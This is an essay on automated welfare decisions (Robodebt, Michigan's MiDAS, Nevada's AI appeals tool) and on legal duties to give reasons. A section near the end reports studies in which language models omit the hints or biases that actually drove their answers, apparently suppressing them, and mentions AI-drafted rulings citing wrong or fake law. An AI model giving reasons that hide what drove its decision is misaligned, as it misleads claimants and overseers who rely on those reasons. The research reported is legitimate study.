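The department had legal authority to automate decisions. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, reproduce section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which permits the head of the department to use computer programs for social security decisions and treats the results as that official's own. The computer's output therefore counted as a decision that people could appeal, which avoided the difficulty in Pintarich's case. But section 6A did not make an average evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

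Officials had known of this problem from the beginning. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and included an assurance that the way income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal.

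### Tribunal rulings that the department ignored

Several first-tier members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the predecessor of today's Administrative Review Tribunal, set aside debts on appeal because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. According to the government services minister Bill Shorten, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the tribunal began to question the legal basis of averaging in 2016. Carney made the first of his five decisions against averaging on 8 March 2017.

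Human Services carried out each ruling for the person concerned, usually by looking for other evidence of income, and kept averaging everyone else's. The departments had two lawful options. They could have changed the method, because the law required the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, or they could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier if they thought the rulings were wrong.

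They did neither. First-tier decisions were unpublished, whereas an appeal would have made the argument public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that Social Services "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted to the commission that she had never read a 2017 tribunal finding that the debts were legally unenforceable.

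A recipient therefore benefited from the correct burden of proof only if she appealed to the tribunal, and hardly anyone did. Carney, a critic whose own rulings the department had ignored, estimates that external review corrected 0.05% of robodebts. To appeal, a recipient first had to work out what had happened, which the commission considered virtually impossible from the department's documents.

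The ombudsman's investigation did not stop the scheme either. Social Services gave the ombudsman a new internal legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When the ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but falsely said the process had since changed. The ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this report against their critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

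### Amato, refunds and settlements

In August 2018, an outside law firm advised Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit the averaging. The department did not ask for a final version or act on the draft.

Two applications to the Federal Court in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, government lawyers told Human Services in March that averaging could not establish her debt. The department chose to recalculate the debt from other evidence and try to end the case rather than defend the method in court. Her debt fell to zero, which left the court with no occasion to rule on everyone else's debts.

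The second case was Deanna Amato's. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal adviser, advised that averaged income data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over matching periods. Shortly before settling with Amato in November, the government stopped raising debts solely on the basis of averaged income. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

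In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The 381,000 do not include people whose debts it cancelled before they had paid anything.

Refunds did not compensate people for the distress or for the time without their money. A class action that began in November 2019 led to a settlement a year later, which included $112 million in compensation. Evidence that emerged at the Royal Commission then led to a second settlement. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the Federal Court approved an additional $548.5 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of that, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News puts the scheme's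 total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

Parliament has since excluded the payments from social security income tests, through an act that received royal assent on 18 September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Without the act, compensation for wrongful debts could have reduced a claimant's current benefit. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the payments were due before the end of 2026. Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reported in August that the company that financed the litigation had appealed over its own share of the settlement.

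### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until August 2015, the program could identify a suspected fraud, find the claimant guilty and assess a penalty without staff involvement. Fraud is a more serious finding than overpayment because the agency has to establish both that the claimant received too much and that she intended to deceive it.

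Michigan Public (2016) reported that people had 30 days to contest a fraud finding, after which the state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from their wages or tax refunds. The state's auditor general found that many people had never received notice of the finding, according to the same report. Theresa Martin, a claimant interviewed by Northern Express, learned of hers when she got a bill for almost $9,000, though she later cleared her name.

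Press reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that a partial review found it wrong 93% of the time. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the figures behind that rate. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them.

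In August 2017, the state completed a fuller review of every unappealed fraud finding from the period (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| All unappealed cases decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
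| Unappealed cases also handled by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% |

If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the state reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only cases. The 93% figure is therefore accurate for the first batch but too high for the system as a whole. The best figure for findings the computer made alone is 85%.

These percentages also count wrong findings of fraud, which can include cases where the person did owe money. According to the state, most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. That account suits the agency, and its own earlier figures suggest that in many cases nobody had properly established the overpayment either.

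Those figures appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases in which staff had been involved. In 72% of the 6,872 reversals up to May 2017, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. For example, a woman might earn $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lose her job and claim benefit for the other seven. Averaging spreads her wages over all 13 weeks at $600 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout her claim. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

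During the review, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly record of wages, and it noted that employers were often hard to persuade. The evidence in these cases had not changed, but the agency now treated a missing weekly record as a reason to clear the claimant rather than to find fraud. Thousands of outcomes changed because the burden of proof had moved back to the agency.

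MiDAS may also have lacked information that the state already held. A Detroit Free Press investigation, carried by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found that a major fault in how the system imported data often led it to accuse people without all the necessary facts.

Few people contested these findings, but the low appeal rate was not evidence that the findings were sound. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the combined total of these and the unappealed cases. The auditor general found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, but the later review reversed most of the unappealed findings too.

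The state refunded about $20.8 million, but claimants also wanted damages. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, the lawyer Jennifer Lord filed a suit in 2015, and a state lawyer later disclosed in court that MiDAS had also re-examined claims made up to six years before the system existed. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in that case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that claimants could seek damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed later that year to settle for $20 million.

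### Should recipients have to prove their income?

Human Services defended averaging to the ombudsman, saying that it used the best available evidence and applied only to people who had not taken the opportunity to give better information. A recipient knows when she worked, while the agency may have only an annual total, and she has a duty to report her income while on benefit. If an agency could never act without a reply, overpaid recipients could keep the money by ignoring its letters.

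This argument is a good reason to ask the recipient first, but a much weaker reason to presume a debt. The student in the example met her duty to report her income at the time when she declared zero. That duty did not require her to keep proof for five years, especially when the agency had told people that six months was enough. By the time Human Services wrote to her, her employer was probably more likely than she was to have the records, and the department had a legal power to demand them.

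The defence also assumes that silence is a sign of guilt. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people, of whom 300 were really overpaid, and 60% do not reply. If people fail to reply mainly because they have moved, those who were overpaid will be about as likely to reply as those who were not. About 180 of the 600 silent people will then have been overpaid, which is 30%, the same share as among all 1,000. Even if 80% of the overpaid people ignored the letter, they would make up only 240 of the 600, so most of the silent people would still owe nothing.

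A recipient's failure to answer a notice is some evidence against her if the officer knows that the notice reached her, that it specified the fortnights and the likely debt, and that last month's payslip would settle the question. The agency can then fairly ask her to produce the payslip, while still bearing the burden of proving the debt. Robodebt did not reliably meet any of these conditions.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that would limit the harm when evidence is missing. It said the agency should stop recovering a debt while a person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. It also said a six-year limit on legal proceedings to recover debts should apply again. The limit would help people who have lost old records, though even six years is a long time to keep payslips. The commission also wanted people affected by automated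 decisions to have a clear route to review and plain-language explanations of how the process works.

Averaging does give the correct fortnightly income for someone on the same salary all year, and the Solicitor-General's advice left open its use where other evidence shows that pay was steady. The agency has to obtain that evidence before it raises the debt. In a fraud case, it also needs evidence of intent, because neither a correct wage record nor an unanswered letter shows that the claimant meant to deceive anyone.

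## What administrative law requires reasons to say

In law, the reasons for a decision are the facts the official found, the rule she applied and the link between them. Robodebt's debt notices did not give proper reasons because they did not explain the calculation.

Having to write reasons makes an official check her work. If she must name the evidence for someone's income in each fortnight, she may notice that she has none. Written reasons also help the person affected decide whether to appeal and what to argue, and they give a reviewer findings to test. In *National Administrative Law Conference 2026 Opening Remarks* (2026), Michelle Gordon, a judge of Australia's High Court, adds that clear reasons help the public understand government and hold it to account.

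### When an agency owes reasons

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but judges require them where fairness calls for it. In *Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary had fixed the minimum terms that prisoners with life sentences would serve as punishment. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he owed them reasons, partly because a prisoner who knew only the length of his term could hardly tell whether the decision had gone wrong. Someone who receives only a risk score is in much the same position. Statutes require reasons in many cases where the common law does not. For example, a Universal Credit claimant can ask for a written statement of reasons.

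In 1986, Australia's High Court also declined to create a general duty to give reasons. The main duty there comes from the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977*. Under section 13, a person entitled to seek judicial review under the act can usually request a written statement of reasons. The act covers administrative decisions "whether in the exercise of a discretion or not", so it can apply to a fixed calculation as well as a judgement.

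In *Baker* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court required reasons for a decision that was very important to the person it affected. Immigration officials had refused to let a mother of four Canadian-born children apply for residence from inside the country. The court accepted a junior officer's notes as the reasons, although he had only reviewed the file and made a recommendation. The ruling is a useful precedent for AI-proposed decisions because it suggests that the basis of a proposal can become the basis of the decision when a senior official simply adopts it.

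The US Administrative Procedure Act requires a federal agency to briefly state its grounds when it refuses a written request, unless the refusal is self-explanatory or confirms an earlier one. The Act does not bind state agencies such as Michigan's, but the Constitution does. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that an official who ends someone's welfare payments must state the reasons and the evidence.

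Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own institutions to give reasons for their decisions. National agencies mainly follow national law, and the Dutch General Administrative Law Act imposes one of the broadest duties to give reasons. Every decision must rest on sound reasons, and the agency must state them when it announces the decision and, if possible, cite the statutory provision it relied on. It may omit the reasons only if it can reasonably assume that nobody needs them.

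### How good the reasons must be

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada c. Vavilov* (2019) contains one of the fullest accounts of what makes reasons adequate. An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian agents. The court held that a judge must begin with the reasons the official gave, and that the outcome must be both justifiable and justified by the official to the person concerned.

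The tests in the six systems are similar, but they differ on whether an agency can improve its reasons later.

| System | Test of adequacy | Reasons supplied later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The agency examined the relevant data and explained a rational connection between the facts and its choice (*State Farm*, 1983) | A court judges the decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted (*Chenery*, 1943) |
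| England | The reader can understand why the official decided as he did and how he resolved the main disputed issues (*South Bucks v Porter*, 2004) | An official may clarify the reasons but not normally replace them (*Ermakov*, 1995) |
| Australia | The statement gives the findings on material facts, the evidence for them and the actual reasoning | The agency usually writes the statement on request, but it must give the reasons held at the time |
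| Canada | The reasons show a rational chain of analysis that the facts and the law support (*Vavilov*) | The agency cannot rely on internal records that the person never had |
| EU institutions | The reasoning is clear enough for the person to defend her rights and for a court to review the decision | The reasons should come with the decision, and an institution cannot cure their complete absence in court |
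| Netherlands | The reasons are sound and support the outcome | The agency may repair them when it reconsiders an objection, and a court may overlook a defect that harmed nobody |

*State Farm* is an example of a missing link between an agency's reasons and its decision. The US road safety agency had dropped a rule that required cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court found that this doubt did not explain why the agency had not simply required airbags. The case concerned a general rule, but US courts apply the same basic standard to decisions about individuals.

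None of these tests requires a long document. In *South Bucks v Porter*, the House of Lords upheld a planning inspector's fairly brief reasons for letting a woman in poor health keep a mobile home on protected land. It added that a challenge to reasons succeeds only if their inadequacy substantially prejudiced the challenger. The Canadian court does not expect perfection, and lets judges read short reasons together with the evidence, the parties' arguments and published policies. But it is stricter about substance, and later found a decision unreasonable in *Pepa v Canada* partly because it relied on precedents without justifying why they applied, according to Mondaq's *Don't just do it, justify it*. A standard paragraph that software inserts into every refusal could easily have the same fault.

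### Why later reasons are suspect

If courts accepted reasons an agency thought of after the decision, officials would have less incentive to think before they decide. Claimants would also have decided whether to appeal, and prepared their arguments, based on reasons the agency no longer relied on. In *Ermakov*, an English council refused housing to a homeless family because it was not satisfied that they had suffered harassment in their previous home. In court, an official said the real reason was different. The Court of Appeal would not let the council substitute the new reason.

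By the same logic, an agency that told a claimant only her score should not be able to save the refusal by producing the model's internal log at the hearing. A Canadian court cannot supply the missing reasons either, because the majority in *Vavilov* said that a judge should not write her own reasons to support a defective decision (Daly, *One Year of Vavilov*). Two judges disagreed on this point (Administrative Law Matters, *The Vavilov Framework II*).

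A claimant who wins on these grounds often gets only a fresh decision, which may be no better. In *Chenery*, the US Supreme Court rejected an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission because the legal principles the commission had cited did not support the order. The commission made essentially the same order again for different reasons, and the court upheld it in 1947. The rule against later reasons protects a claimant much less before a merits tribunal, because the tribunal can usually find its own facts and reasons.

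Australia's system of providing statements of reasons on request is awkward for automated decisions. An official who decided a case can recall or look up her reasons. If software refused the claim without anyone considering it, an official who receives a request weeks later has no reasoning of her own to report. She can describe what the software did or work out whether the refusal was right, but working that out would be a new assessment of the case. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) cites the legal scholar Will Bateman's point that the statement must come from the person who exercised the power, not from a lawyer or a public relations expert.

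### One refusal in three letters

In a hypothetical example, a benefit goes to people who care for a disabled relative for at least 35 hours a week. A woman who looks after her father applies. A predictive model estimates how likely she is to meet the condition, and the agency refuses her claim.

The refusal letter might give only a score: "Your application scored 0.38. We approve applications that score 0.50 or more." The applicant can still appeal to a tribunal, because her right of appeal comes from the refusal, however poor the letter. But she would have to prove every part of her entitlement without knowing which part the agency doubted. In court, she could argue that the reasons were inadequate and that the agency had applied the wrong test, since the statutory test concerns hours of care and includes no minimum score.

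A letter listing the most influential features would give her more information: "The factors that counted most against you were your part-time job, the distance to your father's home and his use of a home-care agency." This explains the model's output, and it may be entirely accurate. If she gave up the job in January, she can ask the agency to correct its data. She can also argue that the job is irrelevant, because the statute does not exclude people who work. The agency will reply that a job leaves less time for care. Neither side can take the argument much further, because nobody has established how many hours of care she provides. A court could hold these reasons inadequate too.

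The last version applies the rule to the findings: "Section 12 requires 35 hours of care a week. Your form shows four hours each evening, six days a week, which is 24 hours. We did not count nights, because the home-care agency told us that its worker stays with your father." If the worker stays on only two nights, the claimant can prove the mistake with a copy of the rota. If the claimant sleeps at her father's house on the other five nights, for eight hours each, in case he needs help, counting those hours would bring her total to 64. The agency deciding the claim may answer that sleeping there is not care, but that is a question of law that a tribunal or court can decide.

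This letter does not mention the model, and she can answer it without understanding the model. But the letter has to be true. If the score alone led to the refusal and a person or a language model wrote the findings afterwards to fit it, the letter would present a later justification as the reasons for the decision.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between descriptive and normative explainability, based on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation. The experts discussed a French system that uses a statistical model to predict welfare fraud among 13 million households. They warned that explanations and appeals do not work if the policy behind a system is flawed. Findings tied to a rule can at least reveal such a flaw. If Robodebt's notices had stated that the department treated a yearly average as proof of fortnightly income,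 more people might have questioned whether the law allowed it.

### The European right to an explanation

EU data protection law adds a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The leading judgment, the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a private company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. The company behind the assessment told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The result it disclosed even suggested that she was creditworthy.

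Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In an Austrian case, a court-appointed expert thought that a company should give a woman her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The company would also have had to give her a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the answer.

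The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not readily understand it. The company must also explain why its real assessment differed from the result it had given her. The word "actually" in effect rules out invented explanations, much as administrative courts rule out invented reasons. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must see it and decide how much to disclose.

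The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, with the weaknesses already described. The carer might learn that the model would have approved her if she had no job. A Dutch agency that sent her this explanation would probably have met its duty under the GDPR but failed its duty to give reasons, because the explanation contains no finding about her hours of care.

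The right is also limited to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment extended this to a credit score on which another organisation "draws strongly" when it decides. If courts apply that reasoning to public agencies, an official's routine approval may not be enough to avoid the duty. The GDPR's express rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply where the decision rests on a contract or on consent. Where a statute authorises the automation instead, as is usual in government, that statute must itself contain suitable safeguards.

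### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, covers both solely automated decisions and those where an official makes the final choice. It applies when an organisation decides "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

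The second part of that explanation is closer to a statement of reasons than anything in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. For the carer, the main elements would presumably include the 35-hour rule and the agency's view of her hours. But the article does not expressly require findings of fact or a reference to the evidence, and the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted it.

Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed much of the law on high-risk systems without changing Article 86. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the regulation moved the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The new timetable does not settle whether anyone can use Article 86 before then. An agency could argue that nobody can, because no system yet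 counts as high-risk. A claimant could answer that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

The wait could be longer for systems already in use. The act applies to systems in service before the classification rules start only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must take steps to comply by 2 August 2030 either way. An agency with an old, unchanged system might claim that this later date also applies to Article 86. The article may not cover simple rule-based software, because the act does not treat a program that only carries out rules written by people as AI, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it.

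### Do the existing duties already cover AI?

Some lawyers think administrative law needs little change. Huggins cites Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who argue that US agencies' use of machine learning can fit comfortably within existing law, and Marion Oswald, who thinks the English duty to give reasons could apply to algorithms. Gordon likewise argues that the ordinary disciplines of administrative law become more important under new pressures, and she lists the capacity to give intelligible reasons as one of the conditions for using AI.

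This view has practical advantages. A duty to justify a refusal applies whether the agency used a spreadsheet, a neural network or a clerk, so nobody has to argue about what counts as AI. It also leaves the agency responsible for any difficulty in explaining its own technology. If the agency cannot state findings that support a refusal without referring to the score, it lacks adequate reasons and should not refuse.

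The argument is persuasive for an individual refusal that clearly triggers the duty to give reasons, but many uses of software do not clearly trigger it. In Australia, a recommendation, or a risk score that sends someone's claim for investigation, usually comes with no right to reasons because it is only a step towards a decision. The 1977 act, as amended, also excludes assessments and calculations of tax, so there is no right to a statement of reasons for them under section 13. After Pintarich's case, an agency could also argue that a letter nobody considered was not a decision.

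Even where the duty to give reasons applies, a right to reasons on request does little to ensure that bulk decisions have a proper basis. Suppose an agency issues 20,000 automated decisions a week and 1% of the recipients ask for reasons. Staff could write 200 careful statements without anyone checking the basis for the other 19,800 decisions.

Bulk decisions also make it important to state the rule that the software applied. Huggins points out that code has a narrower vocabulary than legislation and that programmers often lack legal expertise, so legislation can lose some of its meaning when it is translated into code. If the carer's statute requires an average of 35 hours a week but the code requires 35 hours in every week, a letter that quotes the statute will hide the error from everyone who receives it. Australian courts can rule on what a statute means only in a real dispute, so they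 cannot correct such a misreading while engineers are designing the system.

Huggins concludes that both judges and legislators need to adapt the law. The tests for adequate reasons already seem demanding enough, since a bare score would fail all of them. Legislators could do more by extending the duty to give reasons to every automated decision against a person, whether or not she asks for them. Dutch law already requires something close to this and did so throughout the childcare benefits scandal. Even so, when the tax authority demanded large repayments from thousands of parents, many could not find out what they had done wrong.

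## When a language model writes the reasons

If the law required reasons with every automated refusal, an agency could have a language model write them. The agency could send 20,000 individual letters a week, each citing the right section of the statute and the claimant's own documents. Many would probably look adequate to a court.

But the letters may not be worth much. Reasons help someone to appeal only if they state what the decision was based on, and a language model can write persuasive reasons for an outcome that it, or another program, reached in some other way. So well-written reasons are no longer fair evidence that anyone considered the case. They used to be, because an official could hardly write a detailed letter without reading the file.

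### False reasons can still help an appellant

A stated reason can help a citizen contest a decision even if it isn't the real reason for it. Suppose that, to fit the carer's low score, a language model wrote that she provides only 24 hours of care a week. She can still prove that the true figure is 64, and a merits tribunal can award the benefit without hearing about the score. This is possible because the letter addressed the statutory test, and the tribunal applies that test for itself.

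She is worse off if the agency decides again. An internal reviewer might correct her hours and put the case back through the same system, which would still give her a low score and could write new findings to justify a second refusal. False reasons can also conceal unlawful ones. If her address lowered her score, a letter about her hours gives her no reason to ask about it.

### Does the stated reasoning match what drove the answer?

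If an agency uses a predictive model to decide the outcome and then has a language model justify it, the stated reasons will be false because the language model had no part in the decision. If one language model does both jobs, its reasons may not match what drove the outcome. Researchers have tried to measure how often they match.

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. To test whether these steps are a faithful account of the model's reasoning, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

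Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions on academic subjects and six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those 10,276 runs. For hints that test sycophancy, the tendency to go along with someone else's opinion, the average was 53.9%. A benefit file could easily contain a similar hint, such as a caseworker's note that she suspects fraud.

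A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers, which are the closer equivalent of a decision letter. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in the answer. The gap may instead arise because final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning before them, and because a keyword search can count a passing mention as an admission. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), therefore compares the two texts case by case.

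The exact percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Even the best model in his experiment did not mention the hint in about one case in ten.

Exam questions also differ greatly from benefit claims. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) studied more similar decisions, in which models assessed job applicants, university applicants and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The method searches for features of an application that significantly change the decisions, and discards any that the model mentions in its reasoning. It found some features that had influenced decisions without appearing in the stated reasoning.

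*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) compared models' interview answers about immigration decisions with their choices between hypothetical applicants. The models answered that gender should not matter, but their choices slightly favoured women. The experiment included GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the interviews collected general statements of principle, not reasons for particular decisions. None of these experiments used real government files or the strongest models now available. Because the rates differ so much between models, an agency would have to test the system it uses.

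### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada uses a language model in unemployment benefit appeals. Someone who disputes a decision gets a hearing before an appeals referee, who listens to both sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the state's employment department began working with Google in September 2023 on an AI tool for these cases. The hearings take place by video, and the tool receives a transcript.

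Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the planned procedure. The tool reads the transcript and the evidence, looks up relevant passages in a database of Nevada law and earlier appeals, and drafts a ruling. The referee signs the draft if they agree with it. If they disagree and revise it, the department investigates the discrepancy. Disagreeing therefore takes more work than agreeing and draws attention to the referee.

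The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), but the five minutes do not include the referee's check. A spokesperson told The Nevada Independent (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*) that the check could add 10 to 30 minutes, and that a ruling without AI took from 10 minutes to several hours. A ruling with the tool would therefore take 15 to 35 minutes, which saves a lot of time in complicated cases and none in the simplest ones. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the planned savings would only happen if the review was "very cursory". Whether that is true depends on how much of the three hours referees had spent typing rather than weighing the evidence, and the department's estimates don't separate the two.

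State officials approved the contract in August 2024, and the department expected to launch the tool within months. But in tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said that staff had fixed both problems but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected. In March 2026 the launch was still a few weeks away, and the total price had reached $2.6 million. In a later opinion piece for The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll wrote that the tool is in use. He objects that claimants cannot opt out and may not know about it.

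The department's account is much more favourable. In an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), it said the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency. But it submitted the entry before the launch, so these figures cannot describe live cases. Neither the entry nor the later press reports give an error rate for signed decisions. The tool also cannot account for most of the fall in the backlog, which Sewell said had dropped from more than 40,000 appeals in 2023 to under 5,000 by the time of Gizmodo's 2024 report.

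The contract required nine out of ten of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. At exactly that rate, 1,000 drafts would include 100 wrong ones. If the referees caught 70 of them, 30 people would receive a wrong decision signed by a human. The target also covered only the decision, and a draft can reach the right decision for the wrong reasons.

### Why the referee's findings matter so much

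A referee's mistake about the facts can be hard to undo. Under section 612.515 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a party can appeal to a Board of Review as of right only if the referee changed the department's original decision. If the referee upholds a refusal, the board can decline to hear the case. Section 612.530 makes the board's findings of fact conclusive in court if evidence supports them and there was no fraud. The Nevada Supreme Court applied that rule in *Neilsen vs. Nevada Employment Security Department* (2005), in favor of a claimant whose award someone else was challenging.

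Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a court may therefore be unable to overturn a decision based on a fact that the AI made up. The words "if supported by evidence" suggest that the danger is instead an error in the evidence itself. If the draft mentions a warning letter from the employer that appears nowhere in the file, no evidence supports that finding, and a court should be free to reject it. But suppose the claimant said at the hearing, "I never got the message about my shift", and the transcript reads "I got the message about my shift". The transcript would then support a finding that she knew about the shift, and a court would probably let that finding stand.

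The referee could catch this mistake more easily than anyone else, because she was at the hearing. In that respect Nevada's procedure is better than one in which an official sees only the file and the draft. But the advantage fades if she signs weeks later, or if she reads the draft without checking her notes or the recording.

Officials sometimes miss false material in documents they sign. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, mentions two US federal judges whose staff used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and referred to people who were not in the case. In a party press release, *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied* (2026), the Tasmanian Greens politician Cassy O'Connor criticised the state's Parole Board for using AI-generated fake case law when setting parole conditions.

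### Can an official adopt the model's reasons?

On one view in European administrative law, a language model's draft can meet the duty to give reasons only if an official really checks it. If the agency issues the draft without meaningful human involvement, it fails that duty, however good it looks, because it does not show what produced the outcome. If an official checks the draft against the file and the law and agrees with it, she makes its reasons her own, even if she doesn't change a word. Nobody then needs to know how the model works, because it only made the decision faster. A language model has an advantage here over a model that produces only a risk score, because an official can check every sentence of a draft.

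This is a sensible rule for a case with one right answer, such as whether someone provides 35 hours of care. But an official who checks every sentence may still miss what the draft leaves out, and Nevada's tool overlooked documents in testing. The rule is also less effective where the law allows several outcomes. Suppose a model slightly favours women in borderline cases. Each draft may give lawful and accurate reasons that an official could honestly agree with, while men as a group still do worse.

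Pasquale argues that in most cases a responsible official must do more than check the arguments. She must engage with them herself and cannot delegate this to a machine. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person.

His main legal authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A statute required the minister to consider representations about whether the land was sacred to Aboriginal women, and he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that a minister may have help finding out what the documents say, but must then evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel was stricter about summaries and wrote, "A mere summary of them cannot suffice for this purpose". In her view, a minister who reads only a summary considers someone else's view of the representations.

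A referee who signed a draft without going back to the evidence would fail that test. It is less clear how much an official must read to pass it. Pasquale thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read all of the more than 700 pages of submissions in a later case, *Carrascalao*, and asks for careful attention to the core arguments. The duty in *Tickner* also came from the wording of one statute. American law focuses more on whether the agency explained its decision, and Pasquale notes that it lacks the British and Australian doctrine that lets people challenge an official who relied on technology instead of using her own discretion. A claimant in Nevada therefore could not simply cite these rulings.

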